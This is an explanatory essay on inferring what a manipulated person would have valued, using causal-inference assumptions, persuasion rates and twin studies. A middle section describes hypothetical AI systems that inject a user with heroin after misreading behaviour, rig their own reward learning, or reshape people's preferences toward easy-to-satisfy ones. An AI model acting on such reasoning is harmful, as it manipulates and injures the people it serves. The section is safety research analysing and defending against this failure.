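# Inferring what a manipulated person would have valued from comparable people who were not manipulated

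## The problem and what a comparison with other people assumes

Drugs, propaganda, closed religious groups and persuasive software can change what a person cares about. Sometimes the change lasts, and sometimes nobody recorded what the person cared about before it. A doctor, judge or AI designer who wants to respect that person's own values must then estimate them from other evidence, often only from other people, such as a sister, colleagues of the same age or residents of the next town. Causal inference, a branch of statistics, estimates what would have happened under different conditions. Its assumptions fit values less well than they fit its textbook examples, such as heart transplants and school programmes.

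Nora, an invented example, is fifty-two and keeps the books for a furniture company. Three years ago a political movement started sending her videos, and she watched them most evenings for two years. The movement made them to replace people's trust in their own judgement with loyalty to the group. This worked on Nora, and the change has lasted even though she no longer watches. She kept no diary, never made a will, never filled in a survey, and nobody remembers her talking about independence or group loyalty. Today she scores 2 on a questionnaire that measures, from 0 to 10, how much a person cares about deciding for herself rather than doing as her group expects. What would she score today if the videos had never reached her?

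### Two values, one of them out of sight

V(1) is the value a person holds after the influence, and V(0) is the value they would hold now if the influence had never happened. Nora's V(1) is 2, but her V(0), her counterfactual value, is unknown.

V(0) may differ from the value Nora held three years ago, because people change in three years even without a movement's influence. A record of that earlier value, a baseline, would still be excellent evidence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) met the same difficulty in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, where they wanted a standard for judging software that picks what users see online. They described a user's initial preferences as a "very crude" standard. They proposed instead the way preferences would have moved without the system, which they approximated with a recommender that picks items at random.

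Their need for an approximation points to a gap in the definition, which doesn't say what Nora would have done with her evenings instead. She might have read novels, joined a choir, or perhaps joined a rival movement. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a man who has a fatal heart attack at forty-nine if he gains 20 kilograms by exercising less, but not if he gains them by eating more. So "had he gained 20 kilograms" doesn't determine a single outcome, and neither does "had the videos never reached Nora" until someone specifies the alternative. Here the alternative is that she spent those evenings as she had the year before. A different alternative can give a different V(0), so anyone who chooses it after seeing the possible answers can steer the result.

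Even with the alternative fixed, nobody can observe both values in Nora. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. We can't observe the same unit both with and without the cause, so we can't observe the cause's effect on that unit. If a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test, nobody can observe the score the same child would have got that year under the old programme. In Holland's light switch example, we can compare the lamp with the switch on and off only because the room returns to its earlier state, a property he calls causal transience. Nora lacks this property because the change in her is permanent, and no one measured her beforehand.

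Asking Nora does not solve the problem, because she may sincerely say that the videos showed her what she had always believed. Paul and Healy (2018), in *Transformative Treatments*, imagine psychologists who let a vampire bite a randomly chosen group of undergraduate volunteers. Every bitten student reports a richer life and no wish to go back. Paul and Healy argue that neither the treatments and outcomes nor the students' own accounts can show whether the bite uncovered a hidden taste for vampire life or created one.

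The same argument limits what we can learn from comparison people. They may support an estimate that Nora's V(0) is 7, but that estimate would not show whether the videos overwrote a 7 or released her from a 7 she had never much liked. Whether V(0) should outrank V(1) is an ethical question that remains after V(0) has been estimated.

### Three kinds of substitute

One way to use other people is to find a single person and assume that they would have responded exactly as Nora would. Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity, and laboratories rely on it when they treat one of two carefully prepared specimens and leave the other alone. The nearest human equivalent is a relative. If Nora's sister Edith never saw the videos and scores 7, then under unit homogeneity Nora's V(0) is also 7.

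People do not have exact duplicates, though, so scientists ask about a group instead of an individual, as Paul and Healy describe. Researchers match Nora with people who share her recorded characteristics, such as age, income and education, and average those people's scores. Holland calls this the "statistical solution". It replaces the effect on one unit, which nobody can observe, with an average that researchers can estimate over many units.

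In a weighted composite, some people count for more than others. If Edith scores 7, a colleague 4 and a neighbour 9, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a composite score of 3.5 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 6.5. The analyst picks weights that make the composite resemble Nora in whatever the records contain about her from before the videos.

Comparing the manipulated person with a relative, a matched group, or a weighted composite of other people is arithmetically the same method. A relative is a composite with all the weight on one person, and a matched group is a composite with equal weights. All three comparisons therefore need the same assumptions, although the most doubtful ones are different for a sister than for a thousand strangers.

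### The four assumptions

Four things have to hold before anyone can read even the typical V(0) of people like Nora off somebody else's score.

1. The comparison people resemble her in V(0), given what is on record about her and about them.
2. Such people exist.
3. The influence has not reached them, or it reached them and left their values as they were.
4. The questionnaire measures their values in the same way as it measures hers.

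Let X be a person's recorded characteristics and x be Nora's. S = 1 for people the influence changed, including Nora, and C = 1 for the comparison people. V is the value a person actually holds today, M is their questionnaire score, Pr is a probability and E is an average. A vertical bar means "among people with".

1. E[V(0) | C = 1, X = x] = E[V(0) | S = 1, X = x]
2. Pr(C = 1 | X = x) > 0
3. V = V(0) for everyone with C = 1
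4. E[M − V | C = 1, X = x] = E[M − V | S = 1, X = x] = b

The b is the questionnaire's average error, which may be any number so long as it is the same in both groups. Together the assumptions give

E[M | C = 1, X = x] = E[V | C = 1, X = x] + b = E[V(0) | C = 1, X = x] + b = E[V(0) | S = 1, X = x] + b.

The first equality assumes that both groups are measured equally, the second that the comparison people were not influenced, and the last that the two groups resemble each other in V(0). The left-hand side has a value only if comparison people exist. If b is zero, their average score equals the average V(0) of the people who share Nora's record and whom the videos changed. If b is not zero, it still cancels when one subtracts the comparison people's average score from the changed people's present average score.

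Hernán and Robins use close relatives of the first three conditions under the names exchangeability, positivity and consistency, and they describe such conditions as "often heroic". Only the existence of comparison people can be checked by counting. Nobody can check the resemblance in V(0), because only V(1) can be observed for people who were manipulated. Hernán and Robins illustrate this problem, called unmeasured confounding, with a study of heart transplants in which doctors prefer to operate on nonsmokers and the investigators don't know it. Patients with similar records can then differ in smoking, which affects both their chance of a transplant and their chance of dying. Recording smoking would let the investigators adjust for it, but not for any other unrecorded difference.

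Recording more characteristics makes the resemblance more believable, but it also leaves fewer people to compare with. Ten yes-or-no characteristics sort people into 1,024 types, so a survey of 5,000 people has about five of each on average. Fifteen characteristics give 32,768 types, most of which contain no one in the survey.

The more closely people resemble Nora, the more likely they are to have been influenced as well. The people most like her live in her town, know her friends and use the same websites, so the movement has probably reached some of them too. Edith may never have watched a video, but she may still have heard about the movement from Nora at lunch every Sunday for three years. Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one person alters another person's outcome. If those lunches have lowered Edith's score for independence from 8 to 7, it is no longer her V(0),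 and the estimate for Nora includes the influence it was supposed to exclude.

Manipulation can directly undermine the measurement assumption. If the movement taught Nora to call obedience "real freedom", she and Edith can give the same answer on a questionnaire and mean opposite things. Adding questions may not help. Hammerton and Munafò (2021) warn in *Causal inference with observational data* that combining several self-report questions may not remove an error if its source affects all of them.

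*Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports Spiegelman's view that the usual requirement of no interference and a single version of each treatment is mostly unnecessary for valid causal estimates, and that adjusting for differences from before the treatment usually changes little. According to the post, the claim about adjustment holds for the medical studies Spiegelman has worked on but is doubtful for social science, especially where a treatment affects some people much more than others and the sample differs a lot from the population of interest. Nora's case has both features, because the videos affected some viewers a lot and others not at all, and the comparison people are by definition people they did not affect.

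### Who met the influence, and who gave way to it

Exposed people are those who encountered the influence. They are swayed if it changed them, so that their V(1) differs from their V(0), and resistant if it did not, so that the two are equal. A viewer who already agreed with the movement therefore counts as resistant, as does one whom nothing could persuade.

Research on persuasion distinguishes between those two kinds of unmoved people. Suppose 100 people watch the videos. Forty would have put the group first anyway, the videos persuade 15 of the other 60 to do so, and nobody changes in the opposite direction. The average effect is 15 percentage points. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) defines the persuasion rate as the probability that people who would not otherwise act as a message urges will do so if they are exposed to it. Here that is 15 out of 60, or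 25 per cent. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) adds a backward rate, which divides the same 15 by everyone who now holds the promoted view. That is 15 out of 55, or about 27 per cent. An observer who knows only that someone is one of the 55 should therefore think that the videos probably did not change that person's view. Nora's story stipulates that she was swayed, but observers can seldom be that certain in real cases.

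The resemblance assumption can fail at two points. One is selection into exposure, where the people who met the influence already differed in V(0) from those who did not. Economics students, for example, may give more selfish answers because the course changed them or because selfish people sign up for it. Paul and Healy note that a study which starts after students have chosen their courses cannot rule out the second explanation. Similarly, if Nora's movement found its audience through the membership lists of clubs, it reached people who already liked belonging to groups. People outside its audience would then have a higher average V(0) than people inside it, so comparing Nora with them would make her look more independent than she would have been without the movement. Randomly assigning who saw the videos would remove this error.

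The lottery would not remove selection into susceptibility, in which the people who were swayed had different values from those who resisted even before the influence. Viewers who already leaned towards the group may have been more easily swayed. If so, the viewers who resisted are a poor guide to what Nora would have valued, even though they saw every video she saw. People who never watched are also an imperfect guide, because after a fair lottery their average matches the average V(0) of all viewers, including those who resisted, and Nora was one of the swayed.

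In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) study a milder influence, the way a form presents a choice. They use "consistency independence" for the favourable case, in which people's susceptibility is uncorrelated with what they prefer. They expect it to fail in many applications, for instance because people resist a default only when the decision matters enough to them, and those people may want different things from the rest. They also point out that one observation per person can't show who is susceptible and who isn't. If the value were yes-or-no, knowing that Nora was swayed would be enough to infer her V(0), which would have to be the opposite of her present answer. On a scale from 0 to 10, knowing this rules out only her present answer of 2.

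Since no single comparison is safe, it helps to use several that are unreliable for different reasons. Hammerton and Munafò recommend this approach, which they call triangulation, and one of their suggestions is to use several control groups whose biases run in different directions. Edith shares Nora's upbringing but may have picked up some of the influence from her. A matched stranger in another country has not picked up any of it, but grew up in a different household. If both comparisons give a V(0) near 7, that is better evidence than either alone, provided they do not share some other error.

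### A correct average and a wrong answer

Now suppose that all four assumptions hold exactly. The comparison people average 5, which is also the true average V(0) of the six swayed people who share Nora's record. The table gives invented scores for these six, including the V(0) column that no real observer could fill in.

| Person | V(0) | V(1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 9 | 2 | −7 |
| Petra | 8 | 2 | −6 |
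| Joan | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| Lucia | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Hanne | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Tess | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | −3 |

The estimate of 5 is right for Lucia, but it is off by at least 3 points for the other five, including 4 points for Nora. The videos lowered scores by 3 points on average, yet they left Hanne and Tess slightly more independent than they would have been. The present scores don't distinguish any of the six people, because the videos brought them all to the same score.

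A larger sample would make the average more precise, but no closer to a typical person's score. If the comparison people vary as much as these six, the standard deviation of their scores is about 3.7 points. The standard error of the average falls from about 0.37 points with 100 people to about 0.04 with 10,000, while the typical distance between the average and a single person stays at 3.7. Only a further recorded characteristic that separates people like Nora from people like Hanne would reduce that distance.

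This problem is well known in medicine. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) describes a hypothetical drug that cures 70 per cent of patients and makes the symptoms of the other 30 per cent much worse, so a good average hides a lot of harm. Even an average effect of zero can hide large effects on individuals. In an example from Hernán and Robins, 10 of 20 people would die with a heart transplant and 10 would die without one, but the operation would kill six of the 20 and save another six.

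Narrowing the group to people with the same recorded traits does not remove the difficulty. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, complains that researchers often call the average effects in such groups "individual" effects. When an unrecorded trait alters how people respond, the group's average effect and the individual's own effect can have opposite signs, as they do for Hanne and Tess. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) still treats individual effects as inaccessible and uses conditional effects as surrogates for them.

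The average would apply to Nora if the influence had shifted everybody by the same amount. An observer could then estimate that shift from groups and subtract it from her present score. Holland calls this the constant effect assumption and describes a partial test, in which the population is split into subgroups, the effect is estimated in each, and the assumption is given up if the estimates differ. For the six people in the table, the assumption would put Nora's score without the influence at 2 + 3 = 5, the same wrong answer. The assumption fits especially poorly when propaganda pulls everyone towards one point, because people who start further from that point are shifted more.

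How much this matters depends on the decision. Holland gives the example of a state education director who must choose one reading programme for every first grader and is well served by an average. An official setting one policy for all six people in the table could likewise reasonably work from the average of 5. Nora's guardian could not. Holland writes that for one particular unit the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it". In *Formalising causal inference as prediction on a target population*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) object that the standard framework has no straightforward place for the population a decision concerns. For the guardian that population is one woman, and no later observation will show whether the prediction about her was right.

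Nora's V(0) may not be a single number. Hernán and Robins allow that a person's counterfactual outcome might be a matter of chance, so that a patient has, say, a 10 per cent probability of dying without treatment. Three years of ordinary life could have taken Nora to an 8 or to a 6, depending on whom she met. Her V(0) would then be a probability distribution over scores. The table's problem would remain, because the distribution of scores across six women is not the distribution of scores that were possible for Nora.

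## The AI that gives its user heroin: why behaviour after manipulation is not enough

An observer who cannot find suitable comparison people might instead watch the manipulated person and infer her values from what she does. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Their programs search for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to everything a person might do or experience. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how manipulation can make this method fail in *Heroin model*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong.

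### How the AI talks itself into it

Armstrong's AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then seeks heroin strongly or mildly, avoids it strongly or mildly, or does neither. These reactions hardly matter in themselves, but they are evidence of what the person wants. A person who has been injected strongly seeks more heroin, and a person left alone mildly avoids it.

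The AI starts with a list of reward functions the person might have. Five are simple and range from loving heroin to hating it. They assign 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 to an injection, and the same number with its sign reversed to being left alone. Another twenty are compound, with one attitude to heroin if someone forces it on the person and another if nobody does. Armstrong gives "dislikes heroin" and "hates heroin" a probability of 0.45 each. Together they contribute 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) = −1.35 to the expected value of injecting and +1.35 to that of leaving the person alone. The remaining tenth of the probability can change either total by at most 0.2, so the AI leaves the person alone.

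Then the AI learns exactly how people react to heroin. It also assumes that people are rational and that their actions therefore always reveal what they want. The only function on its list that now fits both reactions is the one in which the person loves heroin if it is forced on them and mildly dislikes it otherwise. Under that function, an injection is worth 2 and being left alone is worth 1, so the AI injects the person.

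The AI's predictions are perfect, and learning more has made it behave worse. By its own model, it has not changed anyone's preferences, because the compound function was already true of the person before the injection. Most people would say that the heroin overwrote what the person wanted. If so, the person would seek heroin after an injection whatever they had valued before, so their seeking it would not reveal those earlier values. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so the AI cannot tell them apart by observation. A reader of the post pointed out that the same structure fits a harmless case, in which someone who receives a single sock goes looking for another.

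### Subtracting 1,000

In the discussion of *Heroin model*, a commenter objected that the AI has no grounds for comparing 2 with 1. The person reacts to heroin or to its absence but never chooses between them, so "U1 if drugged, U2 otherwise" predicts the same behaviour as "U1 minus 1,000 if drugged, U2 otherwise". The table shows this with invented values for two of the possible reactions.

| What happens | U1 if drugged, U2 otherwise | U1 − 1,000 if drugged, U2 otherwise |
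|---|---|---|
| Drugged, then seeks heroin | 2 | −998 |
| Drugged, then avoids it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Left alone, then seeks heroin | 0 | 0 |
| Left alone, then avoids it | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, a drugged person scores 2 points more by seeking heroin than by avoiding it, and a person left alone scores 1 point more by avoiding it than by seeking it. But the AI chooses whether to drug the person. In the first column, drugging the person scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the AI injects them. In the second, the scores are −998 and 1, so it doesn't.

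Allowing for erratic choices does not help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that in the standard model of noisy choice, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values. Under the first function, a drugged person values seeking heroin 2 more than avoiding it, so they seek it at odds of e² to 1, or about 88 per cent of the time. Subtracting 1,000 from both values changes neither the difference nor the odds. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a quantity that depends on the person's situation, however rich the data.

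Armstrong accepted that the two branches need a common scale. He had first thought of the problem in terms of reward signals, so if a user strongly sought heroin after an injection, he took that as a sign that the drugged branch was better. The commenter asked why it wasn't a sign that going without heroin had become terrible, and Armstrong granted the point. Another reader imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. Someone addicted to it would seek it desperately but would have been better off never starting.

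The objection seriously weakens the original argument, because the data no longer give the AI a reason to inject its user. They don't give it a reason not to either, so its choice depends on how its designers happened to weight the two columns before it observed anyone.

### People who can choose

The commenter also suggested how to tell which function a person has. Suppose some event always accompanies the injection, and the person can cause or prevent that event. A rational person would try to cause it if they had the first function and prevent it if they had the second. Someone drugged by force never had that choice, but other people do.

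Suppose 200 people who resemble the user but have never taken heroin are each offered it, and 180 refuse. The odds of refusing are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If the noise in their choices is measured in the same units as the table, being left alone is worth about 2.2 more to them than being drugged. Being left alone is worth 1, so being drugged is worth about −1.2, and the right amount to subtract from the original 2 is about 3.2. An AI that subtracted that amount would not inject the user.

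This is useful because the alternative is to assume the missing number. Economists often do so by treating the value of one action in every situation as known, an assumption that Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions for new conditions. Rawat and Rust also report a proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant. But here the second environment contains the 200 volunteers instead of the user, so the result applies to the user only if we assume that the volunteers resemble the user in V(0). The user may have been one of the few who would have accepted. The volunteers must also choose before they have any experience of heroin. If we waited a month and then asked the 20 who accepted, we would only get more behaviour from people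 the drug had changed.

### Choices need an interpreter

The calculation assumed that people who refuse heroin do so because they prefer to be without it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether preferences can be inferred without assumptions of that kind. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is all the reasoning, good or bad, that turns R into behaviour. An observer has to infer both from behaviour alone, but for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed.

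Applied to a volunteer who refuses heroin, their degenerate examples give three accounts that all fit everything he will ever do. He may care about nothing and have a planner that produces refusal whatever the reward function. He may be perfectly rational, with a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else. Or his reward function may penalise everything he does, while his planner reliably picks the worst option.

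Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do, may not rule out these degenerate accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and on that measure the degenerate accounts are among the simplest available, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a human being needs much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account is more complex but do not prove it, and their measure depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. Their theorem that every reward function fits some planner does not depend on that argument or on the choice of language.

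Better matching cannot solve this problem. If we reverse the signs of both the reward function and the planner for the user and all 200 volunteers at once, everyone behaves as before, but the 2.2 points in favour of being left alone become 2.2 points in favour of heroin.

Nobody believes that about the volunteers, but the belief that rules it out did not come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and infer that people share many of them, because people routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the obvious example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not having a good time. They think a complete list of these assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand.

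The practical danger is ordinary irrationality, which is much more plausible than a planner that always picks the worst option. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If the 200 volunteers were smokers like that and the offer were a cigarette, perhaps 180 would accept, and we would infer a strong preference for smoking from the same arithmetic.

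Evans and colleagues therefore included false beliefs and temptation in their model of how an agent plans, and inferred them together with the agent's preferences. In one example, a simulated agent eats at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because temptation from passing close to the doughnut shop can explain the other two trips. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. In a related experiment, human judges also attributed such detours to temptation. This is evidence that the model captures how people interpret each other, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are correct. Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly.

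Questionnaires have the same problem, because answering a question is also behaviour, and treating a score as a measure of someone's values assumes that people know what they value.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to manipulation, including propaganda and forced drug injections. Three explanations fit the behaviour of someone in Nora's position. She may be rational and have the values she now acts on. The videos may have overridden her judgement and, by coincidence, steered her towards what she now values. Or her values may be unchanged, and her behaviour no longer serves them. The evidence rules out only a fourth explanation, that her values are unchanged and she still pursues them rationally.

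An AI that is nearly certain of the right account could still do harm. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that a person's original values still count, and that leaving the person alone is worth 10 either way. Overriding the person is worth 9.5 if the original values count, but 100 if the new ones do, because the AI can pick new desires that are easy to satisfy. The expected value of overriding is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, which is more than 10. These numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn about this kind of calculation.

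### Defining preferences by a world without the influence

Armstrong suggested a solution in another post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He expects an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences to change those preferences if it can. Designers could prevent this by defining the preferences counterfactually, as those the person would have had without the AI's interference, but he added that "it's not fully clear how to define counterfactual preferences". The post then tries checking whether the values a person ends up with depend sensitively on the AI's initial goals. He found that this test fails when the AI turns people into yes-men, since an AI with almost any goal might do that.

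*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the counterfactual idea precise. An AI told to maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the AI's actions can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with, and uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the AI can discover but not alter.

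An AI can still manipulate an unriggable process. In one example, a fair coin decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of winning for that side. If the AI can swap the two goals before the toss, each goal still has a probability of one half. But the AI's goal will then always be for its own side to lose, which is much easier than winning.

Their remedy fixes a default policy for the AI and asks, for each way the world might be, what the learning process would have concluded under that policy:

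P(R | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(R | history),

where the sum runs over all possible histories. They tested it on a small grid where an agent can collect money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career is medicine. Each move costs 0.1, and the agent learns its proper career by asking a parent. In one test the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking, stayed officially undecided and went for the money. It counted on 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points and earned −0.1 by the correct standard. The counterfactual agent went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

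Making the heroin AI uninfluenceable is not enough to stop it, because it already treats the compound reward function as a fixed fact about the person. The choice of default is what stops it. If the default is to leave the person alone, only their mild avoidance of heroin counts as evidence. That avoidance fits the simple dislike of heroin, which started with a probability of 0.45, and four compound functions, which together had at most 0.10. The probability of the simple dislike therefore rises to at least 0.82. Injecting is then worth at most about −0.45, against 1 for leaving the person alone, so the AI refrains. This result depends on the designers' initial judgement that compound functions were unlikely, because people's behaviour without heroin cannot show how they would value being drugged. The volunteers' refusals could replace some of that guesswork, provided that the assumptions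 about resemblance and rationality hold.

Somebody also has to choose the default. In the grid experiments, the default was to walk to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition even where the father would have disagreed. The same difficulty arose in deciding what Nora would have done with her evenings. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can correct while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical.

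A counterfactual definition can remove an AI's incentive to manipulate its user, but we still have to find out what would have happened without the influence. Designers of recommender systems try to learn from many users' histories how preferences would have drifted without it. For Nora, the evidence has to come from other people, and a relative is often the first one available.

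## Twins and siblings: how much a relative reveals

Courts and hospitals sometimes ask relatives what a person would have wanted, while twin researchers treat one twin's life as evidence of how the other's would have gone. Suppose Edith were Nora's identical twin, with the same genes, parents, age and childhood home. Nora couldn't have a better comparison person, so we can learn about as much about her V(0) from Edith's score of 7 as we could from any relative's score.

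### When only one twin met the influence

The co-twin control design compares twins when only one of them was exposed to some influence. Zellers, Ross and colleagues (2023) used it in *Recreational cannabis legalization has had limited effects* to study legalization in American states. People in states that allow recreational cannabis may use more of it because it is legal there, or because they come from different kinds of families. The researchers studied 4,043 twins whom teams in Minnesota and Colorado had followed since adolescence. By the latest interviews, between 2018 and 2021, the twins were aged 24 to 49, and 40 per cent of them lived in a state where recreational cannabis was legal. In 240 pairs, only one twin lived in such a state.

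Twins in legal states had used cannabis on an average of 19.5 of the previous 180 days, against 13.6 days for the rest. To separate the law from the family, Zellers and colleagues fitted a regression that, without its other covariates, looks like this:

Y_ij = β₀ + β_B X̄_j + β_W (X_ij − X̄_j) + u_j + e_ij

Y_ij is the outcome for twin i in pair j. X_ij is 1 if that twin lives in a legal state and 0 if not, and X̄_j is the average of X_ij for the pair. β_B, the between-pair term, compares pairs with different averages, and β_W, the within-pair term, compares a twin with her co-twin. u_j accounts for anything else that makes the twins in a pair alike, and e_ij is the residual.

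If only one twin lives in a legal state, the pair's average is ½. Her deviation from that average is +½ and her co-twin's is −½, so the expected difference between their outcomes under the model is β_W. Everything the two share, recorded or not, cancels out. If both twins live in legal states, or neither does, both deviations are zero and the pair adds nothing directly to the estimate of β_W.

Across all individuals, living in a legal state was associated with 0.14 standard deviations more cannabis use. Within pairs the difference was 0.11, so most of the association remained. Financial distress was also 0.13 standard deviations higher in legal states across all individuals, but within pairs the difference was −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Family background seems to explain the higher financial distress, which someone comparing unrelated people would have attributed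 to legalisation.

Researchers often make the within-pair comparison separately for identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so an association that is weaker within fraternal pairs than among unrelated people, and weaker still within identical pairs, points to a genetic cause. Bjørndal, Kendler and colleagues (2023), in *Stressful life events increase the risk of major depressive episodes*, compared all three estimates in 2,299 Norwegian twins. For 18 kinds of stressful event taken together, the association with later depression was about as strong within both types of pair as in the whole sample, as expected if the events raise the risk.

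This design estimates an average effect across only those families whose members differ in exposure. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* (Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell, 2022) shows that families with larger differences get more weight. In one of its examples, the effect is positive in some families and negative in others and averages zero, but exposure varies more in the families where the effect is positive. As the sample grows, the usual sibling estimate therefore approaches 0.4 instead of zero.

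Even a correct average would give us Nora's V(0) only if we assume a constant effect, and that assumption fits propaganda poorly. Using Edith's own score avoids the assumption, but we then need to know how similar twins' values are.

### How alike relatives are

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) examines two political attitudes in 1,440 German twin families. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, established conventions and collective security. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a hierarchy between groups that favours one's own. Authoritarianism is close to the reverse of what Nora's questionnaire measures, and reversing a scale does not change how strongly relatives correlate on it.

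A correlation of 1 means that relatives' scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship. Kandler and colleagues quote correlations that Kandler, Bell and Riemann reported in 2016, after combining people's own answers with those of acquaintances to remove measurement error. For authoritarianism, the correlation was 0.88 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins, and 0.45 between the twins' mothers and fathers, who are not related to each other. For social dominance, the corresponding correlations were 0.66, 0.62 and 0.42.

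The newer data agree well for identical twins. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. After correction for measurement error, influences the twins did not share accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in authoritarianism and 37 per cent in social dominance. In Kandler and colleagues' model, identical twins have everything else in common, so these shares imply correlations of 0.86 and 0.63. Ordinary siblings tended to be less alike than fraternal twins, although both kinds of pair are equally related.

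Correlations are lower when researchers do not correct for measurement error. The variance estimates in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024) imply correlations between identical twins of about 0.62 for authoritarianism and 0.32 for social dominance. Some values show little family likeness. In *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of how much people care about the next generation, identical twins correlated at 0.28 and fraternal twins at 0.20. Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues (2018) studied over 2,000 German twin families in *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*. They found that experiences relatives did not share, together with measurement error, were the largest source of differences in political interest and activity.

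Spouses can also be informative. Kandler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Horwitz and colleagues (2023) in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58, about as highly as fraternal twins' authoritarianism. Partners are alike partly because they choose each other, so a husband whom Nora chose decades ago would be some evidence of what she valued then. But couples who come to disagree may separate, so a husband who is still with her after two years of videos may be one who likes her new values.

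These correlations don't show why relatives are alike. Feldman and Ramachandran (2018) explain in *Missing compared to what* that attitudes passed on through upbringing can produce the same family resemblance as genes. One research group they describe estimated the heritability of IQ at 0.75 and later, with somewhat more data and a different analysis, at 0.31. We don't need to settle such disputes to predict Nora's V(0), but she and Edith do need to resemble the pairs in the study. A correlation from German twins who grew up together is a poor guide to sisters adopted by different families.

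### From a correlation to a prediction

Suppose that scores on Nora's questionnaire average 5 in the population, with a standard deviation of 2. Edith's 7 is then one standard deviation above average. If both sisters' scores are expressed as standard deviations from the average, and twins correlate at r, then

best guess for Nora = r × Edith's score

remaining spread = √(1 − r²) of the original spread.

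With r = 0.6, the best guess for Nora is 0.6 standard deviations above average, or 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2. This is lower than Edith's 7 because Nora probably doesn't share everything that raised Edith's score. Edith's score accounts for r², or 36 per cent, of the variance in her twin's. The other 64 per cent remains, so the standard deviation around the guess is still √0.64 = 0.8 of the original, or 1.6 points.

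If the scores follow a bell curve, Nora's V(0) has a 95 per cent chance of lying between about 3.1 and 9.3. Without Edith, the guess would be 5 and the range about 1.1 to 8.9. Consulting her twin moves the guess by more than a point but narrows the range by only a fifth.

The table shows what the formula gives for some of the correlations above when the relative scores 7 on a scale with this average and spread.

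| Relative | Value | Measurement error removed? | r | Best guess for Nora | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | n/a | 0 | 5.0 | 2.00 |
| Identical twin | Authoritarianism | Yes | 0.88 | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| Identical twin | Social dominance | Yes | 0.66 | 6.3 | 1.50 |
| Fraternal twin | Authoritarianism | Yes | 0.60 | 6.2 | 1.60 |
| Spouse | Authoritarianism | Yes | 0.45 | 5.9 | 1.79 |
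| Identical twin | Social dominance | No | 0.32 | 5.6 | 1.89 |
| Identical twin | Concern for the next generation | No | 0.28 | 5.6 | 1.92 |

A relative's score halves the spread of a person's likely scores only if the two correlate at about 0.87, and only authoritarianism in identical twins reaches that level. For most relatives and most values, the prediction is not much better than the population average.

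### Predicting from an imperfect questionnaire

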